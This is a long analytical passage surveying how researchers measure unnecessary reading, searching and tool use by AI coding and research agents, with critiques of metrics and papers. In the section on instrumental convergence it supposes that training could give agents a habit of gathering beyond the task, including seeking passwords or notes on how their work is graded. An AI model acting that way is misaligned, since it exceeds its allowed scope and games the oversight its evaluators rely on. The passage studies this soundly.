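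Testing several budgets shows more than testing one. Suppose an agent resolves 70 percent of a set of tasks with 40 turns, 69 percent with 20 and 58 percent with 12. If each figure is precise enough and the acceptable loss is 3 points, 20 turns are enough for this agent and 12 are not. Comparing 40 turns with 12 alone would show only that 12 is too few, and comparing 40 with 20 alone would not show how much lower the budget could go. The experimenter should also report whether the agent was told its budget, because an agent that is told can plan its reading, while one that the scaffold cuts off without warning may have spent its last turns on a side issue.

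Agents reread a great deal even when nobody removes anything. In ContextBench's runs, on average, about half or more of the code displayed at each step had already appeared. Researchers who count rereads therefore need a control group whose context is left unmodified, so they can measure how many more times agents reopen the removed material than control agents do. They should also count newly opened files, because the calendar agent could make up for losing the helper's file by opening the test file, without rereading anything.

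Even with these precautions, late deletion doesn't test whether the agent had to read the material at all. To test that, the scaffold would have to withhold a file from the start and block requests to print it, while still letting the program run it. If agents still fixed the bug as often as before, researchers could check the logs to see whether the agents had learned the same fact elsewhere or had never looked for it.

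## Measuring unnecessary searches by research agents

A research agent produces an answer or a report, so there is no patch to compare with what it read. Many pages may support the same claim, so the agent could have written the same sentence after opening any one of them. The model may also have known the answer before it searched.

Researchers define a search as unnecessary if the answer would have been just as good without it. To test this, they stop the agent before the search, have it answer from what it knows and has already found, and compare that answer with the one it gives after searching. Leave-one-out removal, which deletes a single search from the middle of a run, is harder to interpret here because later searches often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent can't look up a director's birthplace until it has found out who the director is.

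### Cutting a run short

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, applied this test to questions that six models had handled correctly. They made each model respond again using only the first $t$ of its $k$ searches, for every $t$ from $k$ down to zero. The number of searches needed is

$$k^* = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : \text{the response after } t \text{ searches is correct}\,\}.$$

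The models averaged 0.62 searches per question but needed 0.36. This means 41 percent of their searches were unnecessary, though that is only about one for every four questions.

This estimate could be off in either direction. Each shortened run gives the model another chance to guess correctly, and the method keeps the lowest count that worked, which makes fewer searches look necessary. But if an irrelevant search comes before a useful one, the method counts both as needed. It also leaves out every question the model got wrong, and the model may have searched most on those.

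A model's memory can also be unreliable. Suppose a model remembers the right answer to 7 out of 10 questions, and gets all 10 right when it searches. The test labels 7 of the searches unnecessary, although the model may have had no way of knowing which 7. Whether searching was sensible depends on the value of information, which this test doesn't measure.

### Tokens Per Correctness

Repeating every run at every length is expensive, so Xie and colleagues mainly use a cheaper measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). For a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$,

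$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_{q \in \mathcal{D}} \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}},$$

where $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model generates for question $q$, $x_q$ is the number it takes as input, including search results, and $s_q$ is the number of searches. Input tokens count for less because providers charge less for them. Lower scores are better.

The test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, about half of which have no definite answer. Some of these ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some omit a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). On these questions, the model gets credit for abstaining, which means declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification.

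Suppose an agent faces 10 questions, 5 of them unanswerable. On each question, it uses 100 input and 100 output tokens if it doesn't search. If it does, it makes 2 searches and uses 2,000 input and 200 output tokens.

| Behavior | Total cost | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 1,250 | 6 | 208 |
| Searches on every question | 17,000 | 7 | 2,429 |
| Searches only on the one question where it helps | 2,825 | 7 | 404 |
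| Replies "I don't know" to everything, in 5 tokens | 300 | 5 | 60 |

TPC is hard to interpret unless accuracy is reported next to it. Xie and colleagues treat a rise in TPC as a direct sign of over-searching, but the agent in the third row wastes no searches and still has almost twice the TPC of an agent that never searches. The useless agent in the last row has the best TPC. Similarly, in the real results, the small model Hermes3-3B had the lowest TPC (133) of nine models tested without search, but it answered only 35 percent of the answerable questions correctly.

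The weight of 500 tokens per search also looks like an arithmetic mistake. The paper bases it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. With a weight of 8,300, the agent that searches on every question would have a TPC of about 24,800.

### Accuracy, abstention and cost on OverSearchQA

The table gives the main results. The first two rows are averages for nine models, which could make up to 10 searches per question. The last three are averages for six of those models when given different material to search.

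| Condition | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.5 | 53.6 | 382 |
| Search | 68.8 | 47.7 | 765 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 74.1 | 46.6 | 517 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 74.6 | 45.4 | 1,492 |
| Current Wikipedia | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1 | 50.1 | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3 | 46.5 | 902 |

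Searching clearly helped with answerable questions. The harm to abstention is smaller than the average suggests, because more than half of it comes from Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 61 to 28 percent. The other eight models fell from 52.7 to 50.2 percent on average. (The paper gives the average without search as 54.7 percent, but its scores for the nine models average 53.6.)

Higher reasoning effort nearly tripled o4-mini's TPC and hardly changed its accuracy. With roughly 594 questions of each kind, the differences come to about 3 answers and 7 abstentions, which could easily be due to chance. The higher TPC doesn't show that the model searched more, because reasoning tokens also count toward it. For the noisy web text, Xie and colleagues infer from the higher TPC that the models searched much more, but longer documents would also raise it.

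OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini had the highest answer accuracy and a TPC of about 38,900. The paper compares this with GPT-4o-mini without search and reports that it is 221 times as high. It is about 38 times the TPC of o4-mini with ordinary search, which is a fairer comparison.

In another test, the researchers varied the maximum number of searches allowed for o4-mini. Average accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4 percent with no searches, 59.9 percent with a limit of one, 60.9 percent with three and 60.1 percent with nineteen. Allowing more than three searches apparently did not improve accuracy on questions this simple. TPC rose from 722 to 9,120 across these limits. These figures don't fit the main results, because o4-mini's TPC was 3,527 with a limit of one search but 1,020 in the main experiment, where the limit was ten.

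In the conversation experiments, up to eight other questions came before the scored one. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question when the earlier questions were answerable, but its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly when the earlier ones were also unanswerable. TPC increased with conversation length in both cases, but it would have done so even if the number of searches had stayed constant, because the model reprocesses the earlier turns.

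Searching on an unanswerable question can be useful. Models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when the search returned only documents indicating that the question had no answer, compared with 16 to 20 percent when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13 to 22 percent of what the searches returned, probably because people seldom write about things that aren't known.

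GPT-4o-mini graded all the responses. It agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it counted the response as an abstention and the human did not. Errors of this size matter less for comparing conditions if they affect all conditions equally, but they make a difference of 2 or 3 points hard to trust.

### Over-search and under-search at each step

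Other researchers judge each step of a run separately. Over-search means searching for something the agent could have answered without the search, and under-search means relying on memory and getting the step wrong. The rates are

$$\text{over-search rate} = \frac{\text{unneeded search steps}}{\text{all search steps}}, \qquad \text{under-search rate} = \frac{\text{wrong non-search steps}}{\text{all non-search steps}}.$$

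Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured both unnecessary searches and failures to search when needed in two small models trained to search, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. They cut each run just before a search, added an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, and let the model continue. They counted the search as unnecessary if a second language model judged that the new answer matched the one the agent had reached by searching. For steps without a search, the judge compared the agent's answer with one from GPT-4o.

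By this test, 20.2 percent of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7 percent of Search-R1's were unneeded. Of the steps without a search, 63 percent of R1-Searcher's and 34 percent of Search-R1's were wrong. These models therefore searched too little at least as often as they searched too much. The over-search figures may include some failed searches, because the judge compares the two answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. If a search finds nothing useful and the model makes the same wrong guess both times, the search counts as unneeded, even though the agent lacked the fact.

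The researchers also compared the number of searches with the number of facts each question was designed to combine. Search-R1's searches outnumbered the facts on 51 percent of the questions in the MuSiQue benchmark. It got 17 percent of those questions right, compared with 31 percent when the two numbers matched. It may have made the additional searches simply because the questions were harder or because earlier searches failed.

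*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by largely the same team on training search agents, changes the test. The new test gives the model the search query as a separate question, without the earlier steps. GPT-4.1 mini then judges whether the model's answer matches the conclusion the agent drew from the search. For steps without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic.

One of their examples shows a gap in this test. The question asks where the performer of the song "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. An agent overlooked the name in brackets, searched twice for the performer, and then looked up the birthplaces of three other singers who had recorded songs called "Slow Down". All five searches were useless. The test catches the last one because the model already knew where Selena Gomez was born. It would catch the other four only if the model also knew their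 answers, so it can count a search as necessary even when the search is for an irrelevant fact or repeats the previous one.

### One agent, several over-search rates

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, used two further measures. One is the share of searches that are redundant, such as those made after the agent already has enough evidence. The other is how often the model searches when it can answer the question from memory. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1's method and one trained with HiPRAG's.

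| Measure | Search-R1 (%) | HiPRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from memory and earlier steps (*Search Wisely*) | 27.7 | not tested |
| Same answer from the query alone (*HiPRAG*) | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Redundant searches (*SAAS*) | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Searched although memory was enough (*SAAS*) | 82.8 | 100.0 |

The training runs and question sets differ somewhat between papers, so small differences mean little. But by the HiPRAG paper's own test, HiPRAG halves over-searching, while by the other two measures it is no better than Search-R1, or is worse. The paper's summary reports that the method reduced over-searching from over 27 percent to 2.3 percent, but those two numbers come from different tests. On the test that gave 2.3 percent, the comparison models had rates of 3.8 to 8.4 percent.

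The judge's errors matter most when the over-search rate is low. In an audit of 200 runs, the HiPRAG judge was right about over-search 98.3 percent of the time and about under-search 95.6 percent of the time. But if only 2.3 percent of searches are unneeded, a judge that never flags over-search is right about it 97.7 percent of the time. How far to trust the 2.3 percent depends on how many of the flagged searches were really unneeded, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

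Evaluations need to report under-search alongside over-search, because an agent can eliminate unneeded searches by not searching at all. When HiPRAG rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for avoiding over-search, the model's under-search rate rose from 47.5 to 52.7 percent and its accuracy fell from 59.3 to 58.8 percent. Rewarding it for avoiding both raised accuracy to 64.1 percent.

### Training that rewards only the final answer

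Tang and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to gather more than it needs. They trained a model that was rewarded only for the quality of its answers. By training step 50, it searched on nearly every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches that were redundant kept rising and approached 50 percent.

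The result comes from a small model answering factual questions, so it may not extend to large models that write code or reports. During training, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300, so a list of necessary searches made before training would have become outdated.

A fixed penalty for every search reduced accuracy below that of the model trained without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Tang and colleagues then made the penalty depend on the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the penalty applies to every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used.

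With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7 percent accuracy, compared with 2.19 searches and 49.8 percent for HiPRAG. HiPRAG made more than twice as many searches and was about one percentage point more accurate, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Whether the gathered pages contain an answer

All of these tests depend on a particular model's memory. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether the gathered text contains enough information. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. For "What country does Ali live in?", a page stating that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

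This definition, unlike Jia and colleagues' definition for code, doesn't depend on what a given model can do. A model may fail with sufficient context because it reasons badly, or succeed with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly with insufficient context. The models recalled some of those answers from memory, guessed some correctly on yes-or-no questions, and reached others by filling a gap between two facts.

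To apply the definition at scale, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate whether each context was sufficient for its question. Its ratings agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Because Gemini doesn't need an answer key, it could also rate an agent's context after each search, and any search after the first "sufficient" rating would count as unnecessary. If errors are independent, a rater that is right 93 percent of the time would make at least one error in about half of runs with 10 ratings.

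A more basic problem is that the definition doesn't require the context to be true. Suppose an agent needs the year a bridge opened, and a tourist website gives 1931. By this definition, the context is sufficient and any further search is unnecessary. The agent checks the town archive anyway and finds 1932. Contradictory context counts as insufficient, so the archive page makes the context worse by this measure, even though it may have kept the agent from giving a wrong answer.

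Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* argues against measuring relevance alone, since a page can be on topic without helping to answer the question. That seems right, but measuring sufficiency alone has a similar problem when sources may be unreliable.

### Labelled evidence documents

Some benchmarks provide a fixed collection of documents and mark the ones that support each answer, so researchers can calculate recall and precision as they do for code. The best known is probably *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which has 830 very difficult questions and 100,195 web documents. A typical question describes something through several obscure clues.

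The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that justified each clue, and searching for replacements where evidence was missing. The annotators agreed over 80 percent of the time. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

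GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of questions correctly when given all the documents labelled as evidence for each one. When it had to search, it answered 35.4 percent correctly with a modern search tool and 14.6 percent with the keyword method BM25. The labelled documents are therefore enough to answer nearly every question, and most of the difficulty is in finding them.

The labels are probably not minimal. If a question described a person by five characteristics, the annotators required evidence for all five, although three might have been enough to identify the person. Several documents may also contain the same answer. The labels also leave out pages that an agent would open only to eliminate other candidates, because o3 and the annotators started from the answer. ContextBench's annotations have the same omission for code.

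More searching came with large gains on these questions, unlike those in OverSearchQA. The table shows results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, using the better search tool, at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column is the number of searches divided by the share of correct answers.

| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Correct answers (%) | Searches per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
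| Low | 2.2 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 9.6 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| High | 18.4 | 42.9 | 42.8 |

Some of the improvement may come from better reasoning rather than the searches. Still, cost per correct answer rose almost fivefold as the agent got considerably better. A measure such as TPC would therefore show worsening over-search, even though a user who needs the answer might well prefer the 18 searches.

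Labels also become less complete as the collection grows. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web documents and had to count them all as irrelevant, although some may have contained useful evidence. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents, and *RIVO* (2026) adds newly verified evidence to the original collection.

### Pages displayed and pages cited

When an agent cites its sources, another possible measure is the share of the pages it saw that it cited. BrowseComp-Plus has the data for a rough version. Each search shows the beginnings of five documents, and the prompt asks the agent to cite its sources. In the table, the number of results is five times the number of searches, so a document that appears in several searches is counted each time.

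| Model | Results displayed | Documents cited | Evidence documents seen (%) | Evidence documents cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 109 | 4.3 | 79 | 61 |
| o3 | 120 | 3.5 | 73 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51 | 3.8 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 2.5 | 37 | 22 |

The last column is adjusted for answers without citations. The published citation figures appear to cover only answers with citations, because otherwise Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cited more of the evidence than it had seen. The counts of documents cited are not adjusted.

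GPT-5 cited about 4 percent of the results it saw, but the uncited results do not necessarily come from unnecessary searches. The search tool always returned five documents, so even a necessary search could return some that the agent didn't need. GPT-5 also failed to cite nearly a quarter of the labelled evidence it had seen, and some of that evidence probably helped it find the answer.

Uncited pages can matter in other ways. The agent in the bridge example might cite only the archive, even though it noticed a conflict by reading the tourist website. An agent writing a report on a drug's side effects might read six studies, find serious flaws in two, and cite the other four. The citations would not show that the agent had read the flawed studies and left out their claims.

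Citations can also overstate what an agent used, because a model can write a claim from memory and then cite a page that agrees with it. In BrowseComp-Plus, 17 percent of GPT-5's citations and 41 percent of Claude Opus 4's were to documents outside the labelled evidence. Some of those documents may have been useful but unlabelled, while others may have contributed nothing.

A researcher could test whether an agent needed a page it cited by withholding that page and having the agent write the passage again. If the agent makes the same claim with no other source for it, it probably knew the claim already. To test the uncited pages, the researcher could withhold all of them, have the agent write the report again, and compare the two versions. A new error or a missing caveat would show that at least one of those pages had been useful.

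### From short answers to reports

This kind of withholding test also works for open-ended research because it only requires a way to compare two reports. The comparison takes a lot of work, though, because even reports from identical prompts will differ in structure and emphasis. The researcher therefore needs several reports from each condition and a grading scheme that covers errors and omissions as well as the claims that appear.

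The sufficient-context test partly applies to research agents. A rater can take a single claim from a report and judge whether the gathered pages support it. Judging whether the pages are sufficient for the whole report is much harder, because a request such as "summarize the research on this drug" has no single answer. Joren and colleagues tested only question answering and note that they did not cover summarization.

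Step-level over-search rates depend on each search having a short answer, such as a film director's name, that a judge can compare with the model's memory. A search for "criticisms of this study" has no such answer, and an agent may run it because it doesn't know what it will find. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues say that over-search and under-search need further study in open-ended tasks such as deep research.

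TPC needs a count of correct responses, which a report doesn't provide. Counting supported claims instead would reward an agent for padding its report with easy ones. Labelled evidence works for the few sources that any competent report would have to include, such as the main trial of a drug. An agent that misses one of these sources probably read too little, but reading unlabelled pages is very weak evidence that it read too much.

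## Telling excess gathering from reasonable precaution

The measures so far evaluate an agent's reading after the run, when the answer is known. The agent has to choose what to read before it knows the answer, so it is fairer to judge each read by whether it was worth making given what the agent knew at the time. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, defines the value of a piece of information as the expected improvement in the outcome from having it before acting. The information is worth getting when that value exceeds its cost.

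Suppose a read costs 1 cent and has a 4 percent chance of preventing a failure that costs 1 dollar. The expected benefit is 4 cents, so the agent should make the read. Over 100 such reads, the agent spends 1 dollar and avoids an average of 4 dollars in failures, yet about 96 of the reads look unneeded afterwards. Low precision alone therefore can't show that an agent reads too much.

### Working out what a read is worth

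Write $U(a)$ for the value of the outcome if the agent takes action $a$, and $x$ for what the read shows. Then

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

In the calendar example, suppose the agent assigns a 90 percent chance to a fault in the exporter and a 10 percent chance to a fault in the time-zone settings, and a correct fix is worth 1 dollar. Patching the exporter without looking further has an expected value of 90 cents. If opening the settings file would settle the question, opening it first raises the expected value to the full dollar, so checking the file is worth 10 cents. It is worth that much even though, nine times out of ten, the settings will be fine and the agent will write the same patch. Opening a file that could not change the patch, whatever it contained, is worth nothing, even if the file is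 closely related to the bug.

If a read can only prevent a failure or do nothing, it is worth making when its chance of preventing the failure exceeds the cost of the read divided by the cost of the failure. For a 1-cent read and a 1-dollar failure, that threshold is 1 percent. If an agent's reads have chances spread evenly between 1 and 10 percent, on average 94.5 percent of them will look unneeded, although every one was worth making. If a failure costs only 10 cents, the threshold rises to 10 percent and none of the same reads is worth making. A trajectory doesn't record these chances or the cost of a failure, so careful and wasteful agents can produce the same log.

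Irrelevant code can mislead a language model, so the calculation should count that risk against the read. An ideal reasoner wouldn't face this risk because it can ignore useless information. Its expected result never gets worse with more information, provided that gathering the information takes no resources.

Reads also depend on one another. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study a related choice, how many tools to give an agent before it starts. If $V_t$ is the expected value of the task with the first $t$ tools, $c$ is the cost of the next one and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of cost, adding one more tool and then stopping beats stopping now when

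$$\frac{V_{t+1} - V_t}{c} \ge \lambda.$$

This one-step rule can stop too early. If a task needs two more tools, neither completes the set alone, so the next one appears to add nothing. The same would happen to a calendar agent that had read only the exporter and still needed both the event model and a source for the fact about UTC. Feng and colleagues therefore train their system to compare stopping now with the best later stopping point. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 lookup tools instead of 7, with comparable success. The training used labels listing the tools each task requires. For code, such labels take a lot of work to produce and are imperfect.

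Other researchers are building similar comparisons into agents. *Value of Information* (2026) applies Howard's idea to deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. *CaRT* (2025) describes training a model to stop gathering information once it has enough, for example in medical diagnosis.

### Why training might reinforce gathering

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that capable agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The argument applies well to information, since knowing how a program works helps an agent whether its task is to fix, extend or explain the program.

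The argument alone does not imply waste. An agent that gathers information because it is useful should stop when the next read is not worth the resources it would use, and Omohundro also expected such agents to use their resources efficiently. Predicting excess requires a further step about training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded success, so if reading more helps on most training tasks and carries no penalty, training may strengthen a general tendency to gather instead of a judgment about when gathering is worthwhile.

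An agent with such a habit would keep reading after it had enough evidence, even when the penalty for reading outweighed any possible benefit. It would also gather context on tasks unlike those it trained on, and its reading would grow during training even on tasks it could already solve. It might prefer material that is useful for many purposes, such as passwords or notes on how its work will be graded, even when that material is irrelevant to the task.

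### Other explanations for the same reading

Heavy reading has more ordinary explanations too, and several may apply to the same agent. They differ in what should reduce the reading:

| Explanation | What should reduce the reading |
|---|---|
| The agent is uncertain | Giving it the missing fact or the relevant odds |
| It is checking its work | Offering a cheaper check, such as a reliable test |
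| The prompt or scaffold encourages reading | Changing the instructions or the tools |
| Reading costs the agent nothing | Charging for reads, in the prompt or in training |
| It searches badly | Better search tools or a map of the code |
| Training created a general habit | Further training, but none of the other changes alone |

Models don't always use tools more when they are less certain, though that is when extra reading seems a reasonable precaution. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate how often they could solve it, then gave them tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90 percent of the time, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20 percent of the time.

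Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they can answer without tools. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers reached with few tool calls, its tool use fell by 82.8 percent and its accuracy rose by 3 percent. This fits their explanation, but the training directly favored fewer calls, so it would probably have reduced tool use whatever the cause of the excess. The survey *From Search to Decision* (2026) distinguishes among recognizing uncertainty, deciding to search, and judging whether a search is worthwhile. An agent can fail at any of these without a general tendency to gather too much.

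Checking its work can make an agent read much more, and so can its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its finished changes far more often at a higher effort setting, and Zhuo and Liu's agent read less when told it had a limited number of turns. But the effect of a prompt can be hard to predict. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) gave two small models a budget of 29 tool calls for each question about a code repository, with a running count and advice on how to use the budget. Qwen3-8B's calls per question rose from 18.1 to 26.1, which the researchers attribute to the model following the advice to explore broadly. Ministral-3-8B's calls hardly changed.

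An agent can also read a lot in the wrong places. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a fixed number of tries to find the best option in an unknown environment, and simple search strategies consistently beat them. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, models often settled early on a minor peak and spent most of their remaining tries near it. Judged by the number of tries, this would look like thorough exploration, although the models had explored too little.

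### Familiarity with the repository

A model that remembers a repository seems to need less context than one that doesn't. This makes familiarity a serious confounder, because a model that reads less may not be better at judging when to stop. When Chen and colleagues disguised familiar repositories, agents explored much more and their success rates fell. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, by 14.4 percentage points, on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers chose because models seemed to remember them best. The other three models attempted all 500 tasks, and their rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

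Much of the models' familiarity with the project seems to come from its names. Renaming the project's files, classes and functions, with no other change, lowered the three models' success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points and increased the number of actions they took by 33 to 112 percent. Rewording the issue lowered success by at most 2 points, and reordering definitions within files lowered it by at most 3.4 points.

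Reading that seems excessive in a familiar repository may help the agent in an unfamiliar one. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini in the original repositories. Under the full disguise, it lost 8 percent of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 24 percent. On 144 questions about three other repositories, DeepSeek's score fell by about half a point out of 100, compared with 4.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more are better at recovering missing context. With so few models, DeepSeek could also have done better because it is stronger at these tasks.

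Some of the lost success may come from code that is harder to understand. The check on newer issues is too small to rule this out, since GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 in each condition.

A model's familiarity with a repository can bias a study of how training affects gathering in either direction. Further training may teach the model more about popular repositories, so that it reads less and a growing habit of excess gathering goes unnoticed. If the study moves from familiar test repositories to new ones, the model may read more only because it can't rely on memory of the code, which can look like the start of such a habit. Researchers can limit both problems by using recent or disguised repositories and by asking the model, before it opens any files, which ones it expects to edit.

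### Stating a price for each read

If an agent reads widely only because reading carries no penalty, telling it that each read carries one should sharply reduce its reading. If it reads because it is uncertain, it should first drop the reads where it is already confident. Reading that continues when the penalty exceeds any possible benefit would suggest that the agent reads out of habit or can't factor the penalty into its decisions.

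*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Qwen3-8B. In a toy task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can guess or first check a box, but each check reduces its eventual reward by a known factor. When the model knew each box's odds, its moves matched the optimal strategy in 94 percent of 100 games. With its reasoning mode off, they matched in 20 percent. Without the odds, they matched in 23 percent, but no agent could reliably find the best strategy without that information.

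The strategy that Ding and colleagues call optimal seems slightly too cautious. As their paper states it, the agent should guess only if the most likely box's probability exceeds the fraction of the reward left after each check. Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and each check leaves 60 percent of the reward. Under this rule, the agent should check, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. But guessing immediately earns 0.50 of the reward on average, while checking first earns at most 0.48. If the scoring used this rule, it counted some unnecessary checks as optimal.

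A more realistic task asks the agent to load a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can test each of three format settings or just run its code and see what happens. Ding and colleagues varied the relative penalties for these actions. Even after reinforcement learning with a reward that included the penalties, the agent always tested at least one setting before running its code, including when running the code carried a smaller penalty than a test.

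Once the agent also received odds for each setting, estimated from the file's name, it began running code first when that carried a small penalty. The rigid caution therefore came at least partly from not knowing the odds. The untrained model also always tested first, so reinforcement learning hadn't created the caution. Training reduced the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13.

An agent that chooses better when to search may search more often. In a question-answering task, searching reduced the reward to between 10 and 65 percent of its full value. When the model received an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory, it searched on 65.3 percent of 1,000 questions, compared with 61.4 percent without the estimate, and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

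*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or hand it to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The largest penalty for consulting the expert was 1.5 points plus any fixed deduction, so even a correct expert answer scored lower than a wrong answer from the model itself. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8 to 94.1 percent of trials at this penalty. In a wider panel of 46 models, at least 16 chose the expert more than half the time at the same penalty.

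The models seem to have responded more to mentions of consultation than to its value, which weakens the evidence for a general habit. A model that valued information for its own sake should ask for it more often when it is better. But when consultation was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points, while the expected scores implied a rise of 42 to 72. In four models, introducing a small charge raised the rate by 12 to 14 percentage points. Stating that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, raised it in five models, in one case by 23 percentage points.

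The models also had trouble comparing the options. In a purely numerical task that gave them the accuracies and the price, they chose the better option 58.5 to 69.0 percent of the time, while always choosing the same option would score 50 percent. When given the two expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4 to 99.7 percent of the time.

The format of the question probably mattered too. In the main experiment, consulting the expert was always option 5. Gemma-4-E4B-it chose it in 56 percent of trials at the highest price, but in only 12 percent of trials on a different set of questions where the option labels rotated. The researchers also turned off the seven models' reasoning, which made a large difference in Ding and colleagues' box task. The expert's answer replaced the model's own, so the test is closer to delegating a question than to reading before acting. A version for coding agents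 would charge for opening each file and let the agent decide how to use the contents.

### Tasks whose need is known in advance

Experimenters can also build a task so that they know exactly which information it requires. Suppose the fact about UTC appears in only one of ten files, and nothing indicates which one. An agent that opens the files one at a time until it finds the fact will open 5.5 of them on average. The minimal context contains only one of those files, but opening the other 4.5 is a normal part of the search. An agent that always opens all ten is reading more than it should.

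The right baseline for judging excess is the best possible search given what the agent knew at each step. If the agent reads more than that search would, even when it knows how likely each read is to help and what penalty it carries, then uncertainty and the lack of a penalty are poor explanations for the extra reading. Giving the agent a better search tool would then help show whether it reads too much because it searches poorly or out of habit.

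Ding and colleagues' boxes are a small example of such a task. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build larger ones. The system generates a mathematical problem, solves it, and then turns it into an interactive scenario. In one scenario, the agent manages a shop's inventory without seeing the demand table. Inspecting the situation uses up turns that the agent also needs for ordering stock, and it can't recover a lost sale. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a fixed default policy, and 1 means it matched the best result possible with full information.

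Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score on a test covering five types of problem rose from 0.204 to 0.815 after training with 3,300 environments of this kind. The model did much better on the same problems when it received them written out in full, so acting with hidden information was a large part of the difficulty.

These scores reflect both how well an agent decides what to inspect and how well it decides what to do, so a low score doesn't show whether it inspected too much or too little. The full-information benchmark also assumes knowledge that a real agent has to use turns to get. To measure excess gathering, researchers would need to calculate the best strategy for an agent that starts without that knowledge, then compare its number of inspections with the real agent's. Since the hidden problem is a known mathematical model, this calculation should be possible for at least the smaller problems.

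### Reading after the evidence is sufficient

An agent that has enough evidence may keep reading because it hasn't detected that the evidence is sufficient, because it is checking, or out of habit. To find when the evidence became sufficient, Choi and colleagues had agents answer questions about code repositories after every step. They sampled three answers per step and had another model score them against a reference. They call the earliest step with the highest average score the golden step, and every later tool call over-exploration. On average, scores levelled off while many of the agents kept exploring.

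The golden step is only a rough estimate. Suppose the answers in a 20-step run stop improving after step 5, and random variation in scoring determines which step from 5 onward scores highest. The golden step is equally likely to be any of those steps, so on average half of the 15 unneeded steps are counted as needed. If the answers are still improving slowly, the same variation can put the golden step too early, so that useful reading is counted as excess. The agent also never sees the reference answer used for scoring, so continuing past the golden step may have been reasonable.

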